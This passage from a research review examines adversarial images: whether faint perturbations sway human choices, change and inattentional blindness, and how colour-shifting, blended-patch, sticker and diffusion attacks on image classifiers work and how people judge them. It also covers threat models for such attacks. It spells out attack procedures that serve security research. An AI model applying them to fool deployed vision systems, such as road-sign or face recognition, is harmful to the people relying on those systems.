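| 3 | 396 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 |
| 4 | 389 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object, perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 |

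Participants in Experiment 2 answered a natural question, but a perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In Experiment 3, the two perturbations matched in size and pattern, but the copy with the unmirrored perturbation looked more distorted, so people might have chosen it because it looked strange. Veerabadran and colleagues ran a further test and concluded that this did not explain the choices.

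Experiment 4 is the most convincing because participants answered two questions about the same pair of pictures: which was more cat-like, and which was more truck-like. Their choices shifted with the question, which a general preference for the sharper or stranger picture cannot explain. Its weakness is that participants may have understood odd questions, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, in different ways.

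The bias grew with the budget but was already present at a budget of 2 levels. In experiment 4, people shown perturbations of that size made the choice the perturbation favoured 52 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a network that the team had not used to compute the perturbations.

Each participant made 96 choices, not counting attention checks. If these were spread evenly over the four budgets, each person gave 24 answers at the budget of 2 levels, and experiment 4 collected about 9,300 such answers in total. That is enough to detect an average bias of two percentage points, but 24 answers are far too few to show whether a particular person was influenced.

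The perturbations did not make people mistake one object for another. Both copies of the omelette still looked like an omelette, and participants could choose either one without denying that. When they labelled single altered pictures, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

The direction of the bias suggests that people and networks respond to some of the same patterns. Pictures that affected a test network more also tended to affect people more, though the rank correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29. In a fifth experiment, 396 people compared perturbations from transformers with those from convolutional networks, at a budget of 16. They chose the transformers' pictures as the better likeness 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Those perturbations contained more edges, often along the contours of the original object, and people tended to choose the picture whose perturbation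 had stronger edges. Some of the shared signal may therefore be faint shape, which people routinely use to recognize objects.

### Did participants notice anything?

Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether such reports can be trusted, so they may not show that the influence was unconscious.

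*New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes two criteria for deciding whether someone was aware of a stimulus. Under the subjective criterion, people were unaware if they say they saw nothing, though critics object that they may mean they saw too little to mention. Under the objective criterion, people were unaware only if they could do no better than chance in a forced choice. Participants who felt they were guessing were therefore influenced without awareness by the subjective criterion, but by the objective one their above-chance choices are themselves evidence of awareness. Because the conclusion depends on the criterion, the experiments cannot settle whether unnoticed perturbations influence people.

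Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, tried to avoid the problem by asking people to bet. Nine observers judged the tilt of faint stripes in each of two displays, only one of which actually contained stripes, and bet on the judgment they trusted more. As soon as they could judge the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the display with stripes more often than chance. Apparently, a signal strong enough to guide an answer also made people slightly more confident in it. Some other experiments that Jimenez and colleagues review, including one with briefly shown faces, suggest the opposite.

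The best evidence of unnoticed influence comes from perturbations that change each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels, which is below the brightness formula's visibility threshold for every background. When the limit was 16 levels, viewers in other studies could often pick out the altered picture. It is reasonable to say that very faint perturbations influence choices that feel arbitrary, but too early to say that people are completely unaware of them.

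Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, takes the result as a warning in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that AI could one day manipulate people with precisely targeted stimuli. The experiments only weakly support this worry. They used classes such as cats, clocks and bottles, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether a perturbation could make a politician look more trustworthy. A two-point shift in people's choices between nearly identical pictures might also disappear when they have other reasons for choosing.

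### Can people guess the machine's label?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out why a machine gave an image a strange label. They showed people images that had fooled networks and asked them to guess the network's answer. Many were abstract patterns by Nguyen and colleagues, such as a golden blob that a network labelled "bagel". Most of the patterns were plainly visible, so the study concerns how people interpret them. When participants chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74 percent of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88 percent of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Results were similar when participants were asked what the image was, rather than what the network had called it.

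Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the 88 percent counts people, not answers. Someone guessing among 48 labels for 48 images would match the network about once, so a participant with only two matches counted as agreeing with it. By this method, even 45 percent of blindfolded participants would agree. The average share of matching answers gives a more modest picture of the same experiments:

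| Images and task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16% | 11% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, so Zhou and Firestone were right that people and networks have something in common. The level of agreement depends on the alternative labels offered. Dujmović and colleagues tested ten of the abstract patterns, with four labels for each. One pattern was a glowing orange curve that a network called a volcano. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time on average. When the other labels also fitted the pattern, as "lighter", "missile"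 and "table lamp" fit the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5 percent, compared with 25 percent by chance.

The drop shows that people were often using a colour or a curve to eliminate unsuitable labels, whereas a network could pick "volcano" out of 1,000 labels with over 99 percent confidence. But 25 percent is a hard baseline to beat, because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that also looked like the pattern. A person could see something volcano-like in the curve and still think that "table lamp" fits better. The result rules out close agreement between people and networks about the best label, but both may still respond to the features that make several labels plausible.

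Dujmović and colleagues also found images for which even this weak agreement disappeared. They used gradients to turn random pixels into static that a network labelled with over 99 percent confidence. People asked to match one of three such images to a class did no better than chance on any image. Another experiment used patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the other labels also fitted the pattern, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance, so people can still interpret patterns differently even when many networks label them alike.

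Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggested that the limits of the eye might be the reason, since people cannot interpret a pattern they cannot see. Dujmović and colleagues replied that limited acuity cannot explain why people also fail with plainly visible patterns. Both points are fair, but they apply to different images. Veerabadran and colleagues provide better evidence about faint perturbations, because they asked people to choose between copies of the same photograph and did not require them to name the hidden class.

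### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations can affect people much more if the attacker computes them against a network with adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 participants, showed them altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each, and asked them to choose among nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab. At the largest perturbation size limit they emphasise, about 90 percent of answers did not name the original animal. Perturbations of the same size computed against an ordinary network had almost no effect.

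Perturbations could also steer people towards a particular category. People named the targeted category 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for guessing. In follow-up tests of the untargeted attack, results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so looking longer offered little protection.

The budget for these perturbations was a 2-norm of 30 over 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square change of about 20 grey levels per value. Gaziv and colleagues chose it because random changes of that size leave people's answers intact, not because people cannot see them. By the brightness formula, a change of 20 levels is above the visibility threshold on everything except pure black. Smaller perturbations also had some influence, with the share of people naming the target category passing 10 percent at a budget of 9, or about 6 levels per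 value.

The experiment shows how much more a well-chosen pattern can influence both people and networks than random noise can. It does not show that unnoticed changes can make people see another animal, because the altered pictures contain visible parts of the target animal. The perturbations therefore do not preserve the pictures' correct labels.

McNeal and Ratan Murty suspect that perturbations from robust networks also follow directions that the human visual system is sensitive to, but they leave testing this on people to future experiments.

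In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks classify pictures the way people do. They took four networks with adversarial training and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the networks classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. They made 1,008 of these pictures and had sixty people choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

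On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks matched people's answers only 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time. The other participants' majority answer predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. The networks' low scores are partly due to the design. The two networks always gave opposite answers and people could choose only between those two labels, so every human answer matched exactly one network and the average across the four had to be about 50 percent. The informative result is that no network did clearly better than the others. If one had shared people's categories, it would have scored far above 50 percent and the others would have scored below 50.

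A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, well above chance, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The networks that best resisted attack agreed with people no more often than the rest. Reznik and colleagues used generated pictures that may look unlike any photograph, whereas adversarial training mainly constrains a network's answers close to ordinary photographs, so their results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. A robust network can identify changes that strongly affect people and still place the boundary between two classes differently than people do.

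### Are people blind to these signals?

People do respond to at least some of the signals that fool classifiers. Even at 2 levels, a perturbation that pushes networks towards "cat" also pushes people that way, though very weakly. For those signals, people and networks differ mainly in how much the perturbation affects their answers. It can make a network classify a vase as a cat, but it decides a person's answer only when nothing else can.

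This conclusion does not cover all adversarial images. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks share. The averaging experiment by Menn and colleagues suggests that these perturbations are also the most likely to contain recognisable shapes. A perturbation computed for one ordinary network may rely largely on that network's quirks. Gaziv and colleagues found almost no effect from such perturbations, but their test, in which people named the animal, could easily have missed a bias of two points.

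The findings also complicate the idea that only machines can use non-robust features. People may register some of these features faintly and normally ignore them. Others, like the static that people could not match to any class, seem to mean nothing to people even when clearly visible. Telling the two kinds apart requires a forced-choice experiment, because people who see an ordinary vase will call it a vase whichever kind it contains.

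## Visible changes that viewers overlook

People can overlook a change even when it is large and plainly visible. They attend to only a few things in a scene at a time, and if they have never seen the original, they can judge an altered picture only by whether it seems plausible. Some attacks rely on these limits instead of making the change faint, so they can alter far more of the picture than a small p-norm budget would allow.

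### Change blindness

Change blindness is the failure to notice a difference between two views of a scene. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, demonstrated it with 48 colour photographs and an altered copy of each. In every copy one object had changed colour, moved or disappeared, and the change covered about 4 percent of the picture on average. Viewers saw the original twice and then the copy twice, in a repeating cycle. Each image appeared for 240 milliseconds, with a grey blank of 80 milliseconds before the next. Viewers knew that something would change, and they pressed a key when they saw it. They then had to describe the change, so guessing did not help.

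Five other people had described each scene beforehand. The experimenters counted an object as central if at least three of the five mentioned it, and as marginal if nobody did. Viewers took 4.7 seconds on average to find a change to a central object and 10.9 seconds to find one to a marginal object, even though the marginal changes were larger. In one picture, a railing behind some people moved by a ninth of the picture's width, and viewers needed 10.4 seconds to find the change. They found a similar shift of a helicopter in 2.6 seconds. Without the blanks, the average for all changes was 0.9 seconds.

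Viewers found the changing object much faster when a word on the screen named it in advance, so the blanks had not made the objects hard to see. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people notice a change only while they are attending to the object that changes. Normally a change draws attention because it causes a flicker at one spot. A blank makes the whole picture flicker, so viewers have to check objects one by one, starting with the interesting ones.

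This affects how to interpret tests of adversarial images, because Sen and colleagues' participants had this flicker to guide them, which a website moderator who saw the original image yesterday would not have. Still, change blindness does not last if the viewer keeps searching. People in the flicker experiments eventually identified nearly every change, with an error rate of 1.2 percent.

### Inattentional blindness

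People can also miss an unexpected object because they are attending to something else. In *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), 192 people each watched a 75-second film of two teams passing basketballs, one team in white and one in black, and counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman either carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla costume walked through the players for 5 seconds. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether the viewer had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Forty-six percent of the viewers had not noticed her.

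Some of the films overlaid three transparent recordings and looked odd, but 33 percent of viewers also missed the intruder in the ordinary films. Across all the films, the share who missed it rose from 36 to 55 percent when viewers had to count bounce passes and aerial passes separately. Among viewers shown the gorilla, 58 percent noticed it when they were following the team in black, compared with 27 percent when they were following the team in white.

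The intruder more than once crossed the path of the ball or of a player handling it, so many viewers were probably looking close to her. Simons writes in *But Did You See the Gorilla* that some people looked straight at the gorilla without seeing it. In 2010 he made a second film for viewers who knew about the gorilla. They watched for it and saw it, but missed other unexpected events. An inspector who has learned to recognise one kind of attack could likewise miss a new kind.

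The findings from these films apply best to people who see a picture or a sign while busy with another task, such as drivers. The gorilla was on screen for only 5 seconds, and viewers had a demanding job to do. People can look at a photograph for as long as they like, so the films do not measure how often they overlook something in one.

People who report nothing unusual may have seen more than they say. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared to one side, and 28.6 percent of people said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the experimenters asked these people which side the line had been on, 63.6 percent answered correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In another experiment,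 people who denied noticing the line named its colour correctly more often than chance.

Nartker and colleagues also asked people who had been shown no extra line whether they had noticed one. In their fifth experiment, only 7 percent of these people said yes, compared with 71 percent of those who had been shown an extra object. By the usual calculation, this pattern means people were cautious about saying yes, so answers to a surprise question overstate how many people saw nothing at all.

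### Not seen, or taken as ordinary

A viewer who misses the gorilla will easily see it if someone replays the film and says where to look. Pointing at the change does not help a viewer who sees a green wall in an altered photograph and thinks nothing of it. That viewer already knows the wall is green, and would need the original photograph or some knowledge of the room to find out that it used to be white.

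An inspector who searches carefully will catch a change that relies on inattention, but may miss a plausible one because nothing in the picture looks wrong. Most of the attacks below are meant to look plausible, so it is fair to test them on people who are searching for changes.

### Recolouring what could be any colour

A wall or a curtain can be almost any colour, but blue skin looks wrong immediately. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) describes an attack that uses this difference. A segmentation network first assigns every pixel in the photograph to a type of region. The attack treats people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive, and can change everything else to any colour.

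The attack describes each pixel by its lightness, its position on a scale from green to red and its position on a scale from blue to yellow. It never changes the lightness, so shading and outlines remain. It does not recolour people. It may shift vegetation only to colours on the green and yellow sides of the two scales, and sky and water only to colours on the green and blue sides. These ranges come from studies of the colours people suggest for objects in grey pictures. For all other regions, the attack picks a colour shift at random from the whole range.

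If the classifier still gives the right label, the attack draws new shifts. It multiplies each shift by n/N, where n is the attempt number and N is the maximum number of attempts, so the early changes are small. With a limit of 100 attempts, the tenth would apply a tenth of the shift it drew. The attacker needs only the model's answers. The resulting changes are smooth and coarse, and Shamsabadi and colleagues report that they survived filters and fooled classifiers not used in the attack more often than five earlier attacks did.

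Four protected categories are too few, because bananas, fire engines and stop signs also have expected colours and the attack can turn any of them blue. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) makes a similar criticism and takes its colours from a library of those that each type of region has in real photographs. *SCOOTER* lists the 2019 attack among those whose designers relied only on automatic measures to judge whether people would find the recoloured pictures natural.

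### Patches and markings

An adversarial patch changes only one part of a picture. Early patches were garish and easy to spot. The attack in *IAP* is designed to make them blend in. It first chooses a position where the network is sensitive to changes that a viewer would not notice. For each possible position, it multiplies each point's contribution to the correct label by a measure of the texture around that point, then adds up the products over the area of the patch.

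The texture measure takes the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation around a pixel. This deals with a weakness of Luo and colleagues' formula, which scored a clean edge as highly as a textured surface such as gravel. At the upright edge of a building, brightness varies a lot from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, so the smaller value is low and the attack avoids the edge.

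The attack then changes the pixels inside the patch until the network's score for the target label is at least 0.9. It brightens or darkens a pixel's three colour values together, which keeps the hue roughly constant, and it penalises changes in smooth areas. It does not limit how much a pixel can change. With patches covering 14 percent of the picture, the attack made four ImageNet networks classify more than 99 percent of the photographs as "toaster".

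In one study, 28 people compared altered photographs with their originals. Ten pairs came from this attack and ten from an older method that applies projected gradient descent inside a patch with a budget of 16 levels. Participants identified the altered picture in 4.2 percent of the pairs from this attack and 94.5 percent of those from the older method. All of them had a background in machine learning and most knew about adversarial images, so they were likely harder to fool than most viewers.

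The difference between the two methods is too large to doubt, but the 4.2 percent is a less certain estimate of how many people could see the patches. Participants could answer that both pictures looked clean, and after several of the older method's obvious patches, a faint irregularity may not have seemed worth reporting. Nartker and colleagues' results show that such caution in reporting can hide some ability to see.

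The participants compared the original and altered pictures side by side, looking for a difference. If they found none, it was probably because texture masked the patch, not because they weren't paying attention. This attack therefore probably belongs with those that stay near the threshold of vision, even though it sets no limit on the size of the perturbation.

*IAP* also reports a 70 percent success rate for printed patches photographed next to five kinds of object. But those patches started from the image of a sticker and had to work in several positions, so they were different from the blended patches that participants judged. The results therefore do not show that a printed patch can be both effective and hard to see.

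On a road sign, an attacker can give up on hiding the change. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. They designed the markings to resemble the graffiti that people are used to seeing on signs. A driver can see the stickers perfectly well and still read the sign correctly. The markings only have to look like ordinary vandalism, which is a claim about what drivers expect, and no measure of visibility can test it. (Whether anyone would attack a car this way is a separate question.)

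### Why a network's attention map is a poor guide to human attention

*IAP* places its patches using a map from Grad-CAM, which shows which parts of a picture support a network's answer. A late layer of the network produces many coarse grids, each recording where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate how much each grid raises the score for a label, adds up the grids weighted by these estimates, and sets negative values in the total to zero.

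Papers often use the term "attention map" for a map of the image areas that matter to the network, but the bright areas are not necessarily where people look. *IAP* assumes that viewers are also sensitive to changes in the areas that matter to the network. It reports that the brightest point of the map fell outside the patch in about 70 percent of cases. This finding helps predict whether defence software that looks for such bright points will find the patch, but it is not evidence of whether people will notice it.

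The map depends only on the picture, the label and the network, while human attention also depends on the viewer's task. In Simons and Chabris's experiment, viewers following one team could be twice as likely to notice the gorilla as viewers following the other, but a map computed from the film would be the same for both groups. Networks also use patterns, such as textures, that people ignore or cannot interpret, and these can make areas of the map bright. Even a perfect record of where someone looked would not show what they noticed, so to find out whether viewers overlook part of a picture, researchers have to ask them.

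### Testing six attacks on 346 people

*SCOOTER* asked viewers to judge images from six attacks that have no p-norm limit. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. Each attack altered photographs from a set of 2,966 ImageNet images that showed a single object and had no visible editing. The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 network, and viewers judged only the images that fooled it.

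Each of the 346 participants viewed 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, one at a time and in random order. They rated each picture from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants usually did not see the original of an altered picture. They had to pass a test for colour blindness and a practice task, and the researchers excluded people who failed two or more of six attention checks.

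Quan used an ordinary significance test to check whether altered photographs score the same as unaltered ones, but such a test can't show that two averages are equal. It can show that they differ, but when it finds no difference, the averages may be equal or the study may have been too small to tell.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the averages differ by more than some margin and asks whether the data rule that out in both directions. In practice, the whole 90 percent interval for the difference has to lie inside the margin. Here are two imaginary studies with a margin of ±0.2:

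| Participants | Difference | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.60 | No difference found | Failed |
| Many | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 | Difference found | Passed |

If a study has few participants, the ordinary test would let an attacker claim success for a change that might well be obvious. The test also detects real differences that are too small to matter when there are many participants.

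*SCOOTER* used the ±0.2 margin because the average rating of the real photographs varied by about that much when the researchers drew random groups of 50 participants from their data. The margin therefore reflects how unsteady the ratings are. It does not come from a measurement of how large a gap an inspector would act on. That would matter if an attack had come close, but none did:

| Attack | What it does | Success against the network | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap |
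|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture at random | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours parts of the picture with a colourisation network | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| *Natural Color Fool* | Recolours each region from a library of real colours | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Adjusts the latent code while preserving the layout | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
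| AdvPP | Generates a picture that suits both the wrong label and the original's content | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Generates a new picture from a shifted latent code | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six failed the equivalence test. Failure alone does not prove that two sets of pictures look different, but these gaps are 5 to 14 times the margin, and the tests leave practically no chance that the true gaps are within it. A seventh study, with 50 more people, tested an attack designed to transfer between networks. Only 108 of its pictures (3.6 percent) fooled the hardened network, and the gap was still 1.01.

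The altered pictures often had visible flaws. *Natural Color Fool* tended to spread strong colours over the whole image, and in one case it added an unrealistic red to a photograph of a green lizard. Among the diffusion methods, DiffAttack made textures too smooth and damaged any lettering in the scene, AdvPP deformed backgrounds, and ACA often made the main object look abstract. Diffusion models can generate very realistic pictures, but here they also had to fool a resistant network and stay close to a given photograph.

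AdvPP and ACA also made people doubt the real photographs, which scored 0.59 and 0.72 instead of roughly 0.9 to 1.0. Participants in those two groups spent over 8 seconds on each picture, compared with 6 or 7 in the others. A more convincing attack may slow inspectors down and cause false alarms even when they detect it.

*SCOOTER* concludes that an attack's success against the network is unrelated to how real its pictures look, but the table suggests a trade-off. The most successful attack had the largest gap and the least successful had the smallest, and the rank correlation between success and gap across all six attacks is 0.71. Six attacks are too few to establish whether the two are related. The comparison also favours weak attacks, since AdvPP's raters saw only the 8 percent of photographs on which it worked, which were probably the easiest to alter.

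### Why the automatic measures disagreed

The researchers also ranked the attacks by eight automatic measures and combined the rankings. The combined ranking was almost the reverse of the human ranking. *Natural Color Fool*, which looked the least real to people, came first, and AdvPP and ACA came last.

Some of this reversal may come from differences in the number of pictures. Most of the eight measures compare whole collections. One of them, the Fréchet distance, compares the averages and spread of a network's responses to two collections, and tends to be higher when a collection is small. *Natural Color Fool* had about 2,700 successful pictures and a distance of 147, while AdvPP had about 240 and a distance of 1,865. The other attacks mostly follow the same pattern. AdvPP's poor score may therefore be due as much to its success rate as to the pictures themselves.

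Measures that score a whole collection of pictures are a bad choice for this purpose in any case, because an inspector judges one picture at a time. TOPIQ, the only one of the eight measures that scores single pictures, is unaffected by collection size, and its scores agreed somewhat better with people's judgments. But its average score was almost the same for the most and least convincing attacks.

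GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also rated the pictures on the participants' scale. It put 96 percent of the real photographs on the real side and 95 percent of the pictures from *Natural Color Fool* on the modified side, but only 29 percent of AdvPP's, which people on average found suspicious. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are weak evidence of what software could detect now.

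### Searching viewers and casual viewers

*SCOOTER* recruited people with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and offered the best performers a place on a leaderboard. The instructions listed signs of editing, including unnatural colours and unusually sharp edges. Someone scrolling past the same pictures would surely spot fewer of the modified ones. The results show that people who are looking for alterations notice these attacks, but not how often other people would.

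The hardened network also made the attacks more difficult. The researchers note that the examples in the original papers, which mostly show attacks on ordinary networks, look less heavily altered. But an attacker can fool an ordinary network with a perturbation of 2 levels and has little need to change the image visibly. The usual argument for unrestricted attacks is that they defeat defences against small perturbations, and that claim should be tested on a defended network.

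Average ratings can also understate what an attacker can do. Someone who needs to get only one picture past an inspector can generate hundreds and send the most convincing one. AdvPP's average of −0.52 lies between "unsure" and "probably modified", so some of its pictures may well have passed as real.

A test of casual viewers would give people another task, such as sorting photographs by subject, and ask about alterations only afterwards. It would need a group who saw no altered pictures, to measure false alarms, and a forced choice at the end for those who say they noticed nothing. It would also need many participants, because each person can be asked without warning only once. The 346 participants in *SCOOTER* gave 34,600 ratings, but in a surprise test they would give 346 answers. If half of them saw altered pictures and half saw unaltered ones, the margin of error for the difference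 between the groups would be about 10 percentage points. Nartker and colleagues faced the same problem and recruited 25,000 people.

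## How the threat context decides which aims matter

Whether a viewer overlooks a change matters to an attacker only if the viewer could otherwise spoil the attack. Many papers argue that imperceptible perturbations are a security risk because nobody would notice the attack in time to stop it. An attacker really needs imperceptibility only if four things are true:

1. The attacker has to start from a particular image and cannot submit a different one.
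2. A person will look at the altered image.
3. That person would stop the attack on noticing the change.
4. The attacker has no easier way to get the same result.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered image that people cannot distinguish from the original. They found no compelling example, although well over fifty papers on defences had assumed roughly this situation.

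### Five levels of constraint

They sorted attacks by how much freedom the attacker has, from the least to the most:

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match |
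| Non-suspicious input | Any image that looks real to a person | A disguise that has to get past guards |
| Content-constrained input | Any image with the required kind of content | Spam, or any objectionable picture |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone |

A defence that works against the attacks in the table's first row may fail against those in the second. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range on handwritten digits, the best defence of its kind at the time. When they altered only the background around the digit, with no limit on the change, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also fooled it without any knowledge of the network by drawing a line across the picture at a random angle, which took a median of six attempts. People could still read the digits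 in both cases.

### Does the attacker need a particular image?

In the standard benchmark, a computer picks an image from the test set and the attacker has to alter that one. Some real attackers have a similarly limited choice of content. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to show that match, and someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person needs pictures of that person.

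Many attackers can choose which images they submit. Spammers make their pictures from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with. An attacker who is content with any mistake can submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack. If the classifier mislabels a share *e* of ordinary images, this takes 1/*e* attempts on average. A defence against small perturbations can make this simple attack easier by raising the error rate on ordinary images. A standard CIFAR-10 network that is wrong 4.7 percent of the time would take about 21 attempts, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which was wrong on 12.7 percent of unaltered images, would take about 8.

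Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with the others on this point and set out a different view in the same paper. He argued that the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method leads to one exact point in the space of possible images, which is a vanishingly small part of it, yet for most undefended models that point is very likely to be an error. He proposed choosing a defence according to how often attackers are present. If they supply a share *a* of the inputs, a defence raises overall accuracy when

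a × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − a) × (accuracy lost on ordinary images)

In the CIFAR-10 results of Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 60.9 percentage points at a budget of 8 levels and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 6.3 points. It would raise overall accuracy once attacks made up more than about 9 percent of inputs. In Goodfellow's own example, which used a different defence, attacks had to make up at least 7.1 percent. A spam filter may well face attacks that often, but an app that sorts holiday photographs probably does not. The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful and that attackers stay within the budget the defender trained for, which an attacker who can submit any image has no reason to do.

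### Who looks, and what do they want?

A service that sells a boxing match may use software to find illegal streams and shut them down. A pirate has to change the video enough to fool the software. Viewers want the stream to continue, so they put up with cropping, a large border or a recording filmed from a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues note that pirates already use such obvious changes. The altered video only has to be watchable, so the pirate gains nothing by making it indistinguishable from the original.

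The people who see a harassing picture on social media play no part in the attack or the defense against it. If they report the picture, they do so because of what it shows, whether or not they notice a perturbation. When a thief holds a stolen phone up to a false face to unlock it, nobody else is looking.

A claim of indistinguishability therefore has to specify the observer. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, build this into their definition. They represent whatever checks the images as a function D, which returns 1 when it judges an image to be adversarial, and measure

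ζ = |P(D = 1 for adversarial images) − P(D = 1 for ordinary images)|

ζ is the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Perfect indistinguishability means a ζ of 0, which they consider too strict in practice, so they also define a looser standard called stealth. For the viewers who judged M-Attack-V2's pictures, ζ was 0.40 at a budget of 16 levels and about 0.21 at 8. For the pirated match, D is the service's software, so the audience's opinion doesn't matter.

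### When noticing the change is not the danger

Gilmer and colleagues describe a scenario in which a group of people are banned from a building. Cameras compare every visitor with photographs of the group, and guards make sure that visitors keep their faces visible and behave normally. Because the guards do not know the banned faces, a banned person can wear any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face, however different it is from their own. If nobody is guarding the entrance, the disguise does not even have to look real.

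A different entrance might admit only people on an approved list. Researchers have used patterned glasses to make face recognition software mistake the wearer for someone else. But a guard may compare the visitor with the photograph that the system has matched. Because the glasses leave the rest of the face unchanged, the guard would easily see the mismatch and intervene, even if the glasses looked ordinary. The intruder would do better with a realistic mask that fools both the guard and the software.

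The same problem undermines two other attacks that papers have used as motivation. One is a number plate with faint marks that make a traffic camera misread it. Someone may review the photograph, and a driver fined by mistake can contest the fine. If people can still read the plate, the reviewer will correct the number. The other is a cheque that software reads as a larger amount than is written on it. A bank employee who looks at the image will see the real amount, whereas an ordinary forgery might fool the employee too.

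These cases show that imperceptibility can work against the attacker, because people who cannot see a perturbation can still classify the image correctly. An imperceptible perturbation helps the attacker when a person checks the image for tampering but not the model's answer. If the person checks the answer, the attacker has to fool the person too.

### Is there an easier attack?

Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over, put a bag on it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking the sign over works in any light and from any angle, and it takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for fallen signs anyway, because signs blow over in storms. The very slight alterations to the sign that papers often warn about take expertise and may not work on the model in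 the car.

Human drivers will notice a fallen road sign and someone will put it back up, but a sign altered so subtly that it misleads only certain cars could stay in place much longer. However, the graffiti-like markings that researchers have tested on real signs are plainly visible.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources. Researchers usually measure those resources by the number of queries to the model, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first of the top teams to submit its solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and used no specialised attack algorithm.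 Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

### Deniability and longer use

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less visible change can help an attacker. Someone caught with an ordinary-looking picture can claim not to know that anything is wrong with it, and the attacker may be able to use the same method for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who cannot make an indistinguishable change can still use a visible one or start from another picture, so a defender who prepares only for invisible changes will not be ready for either.

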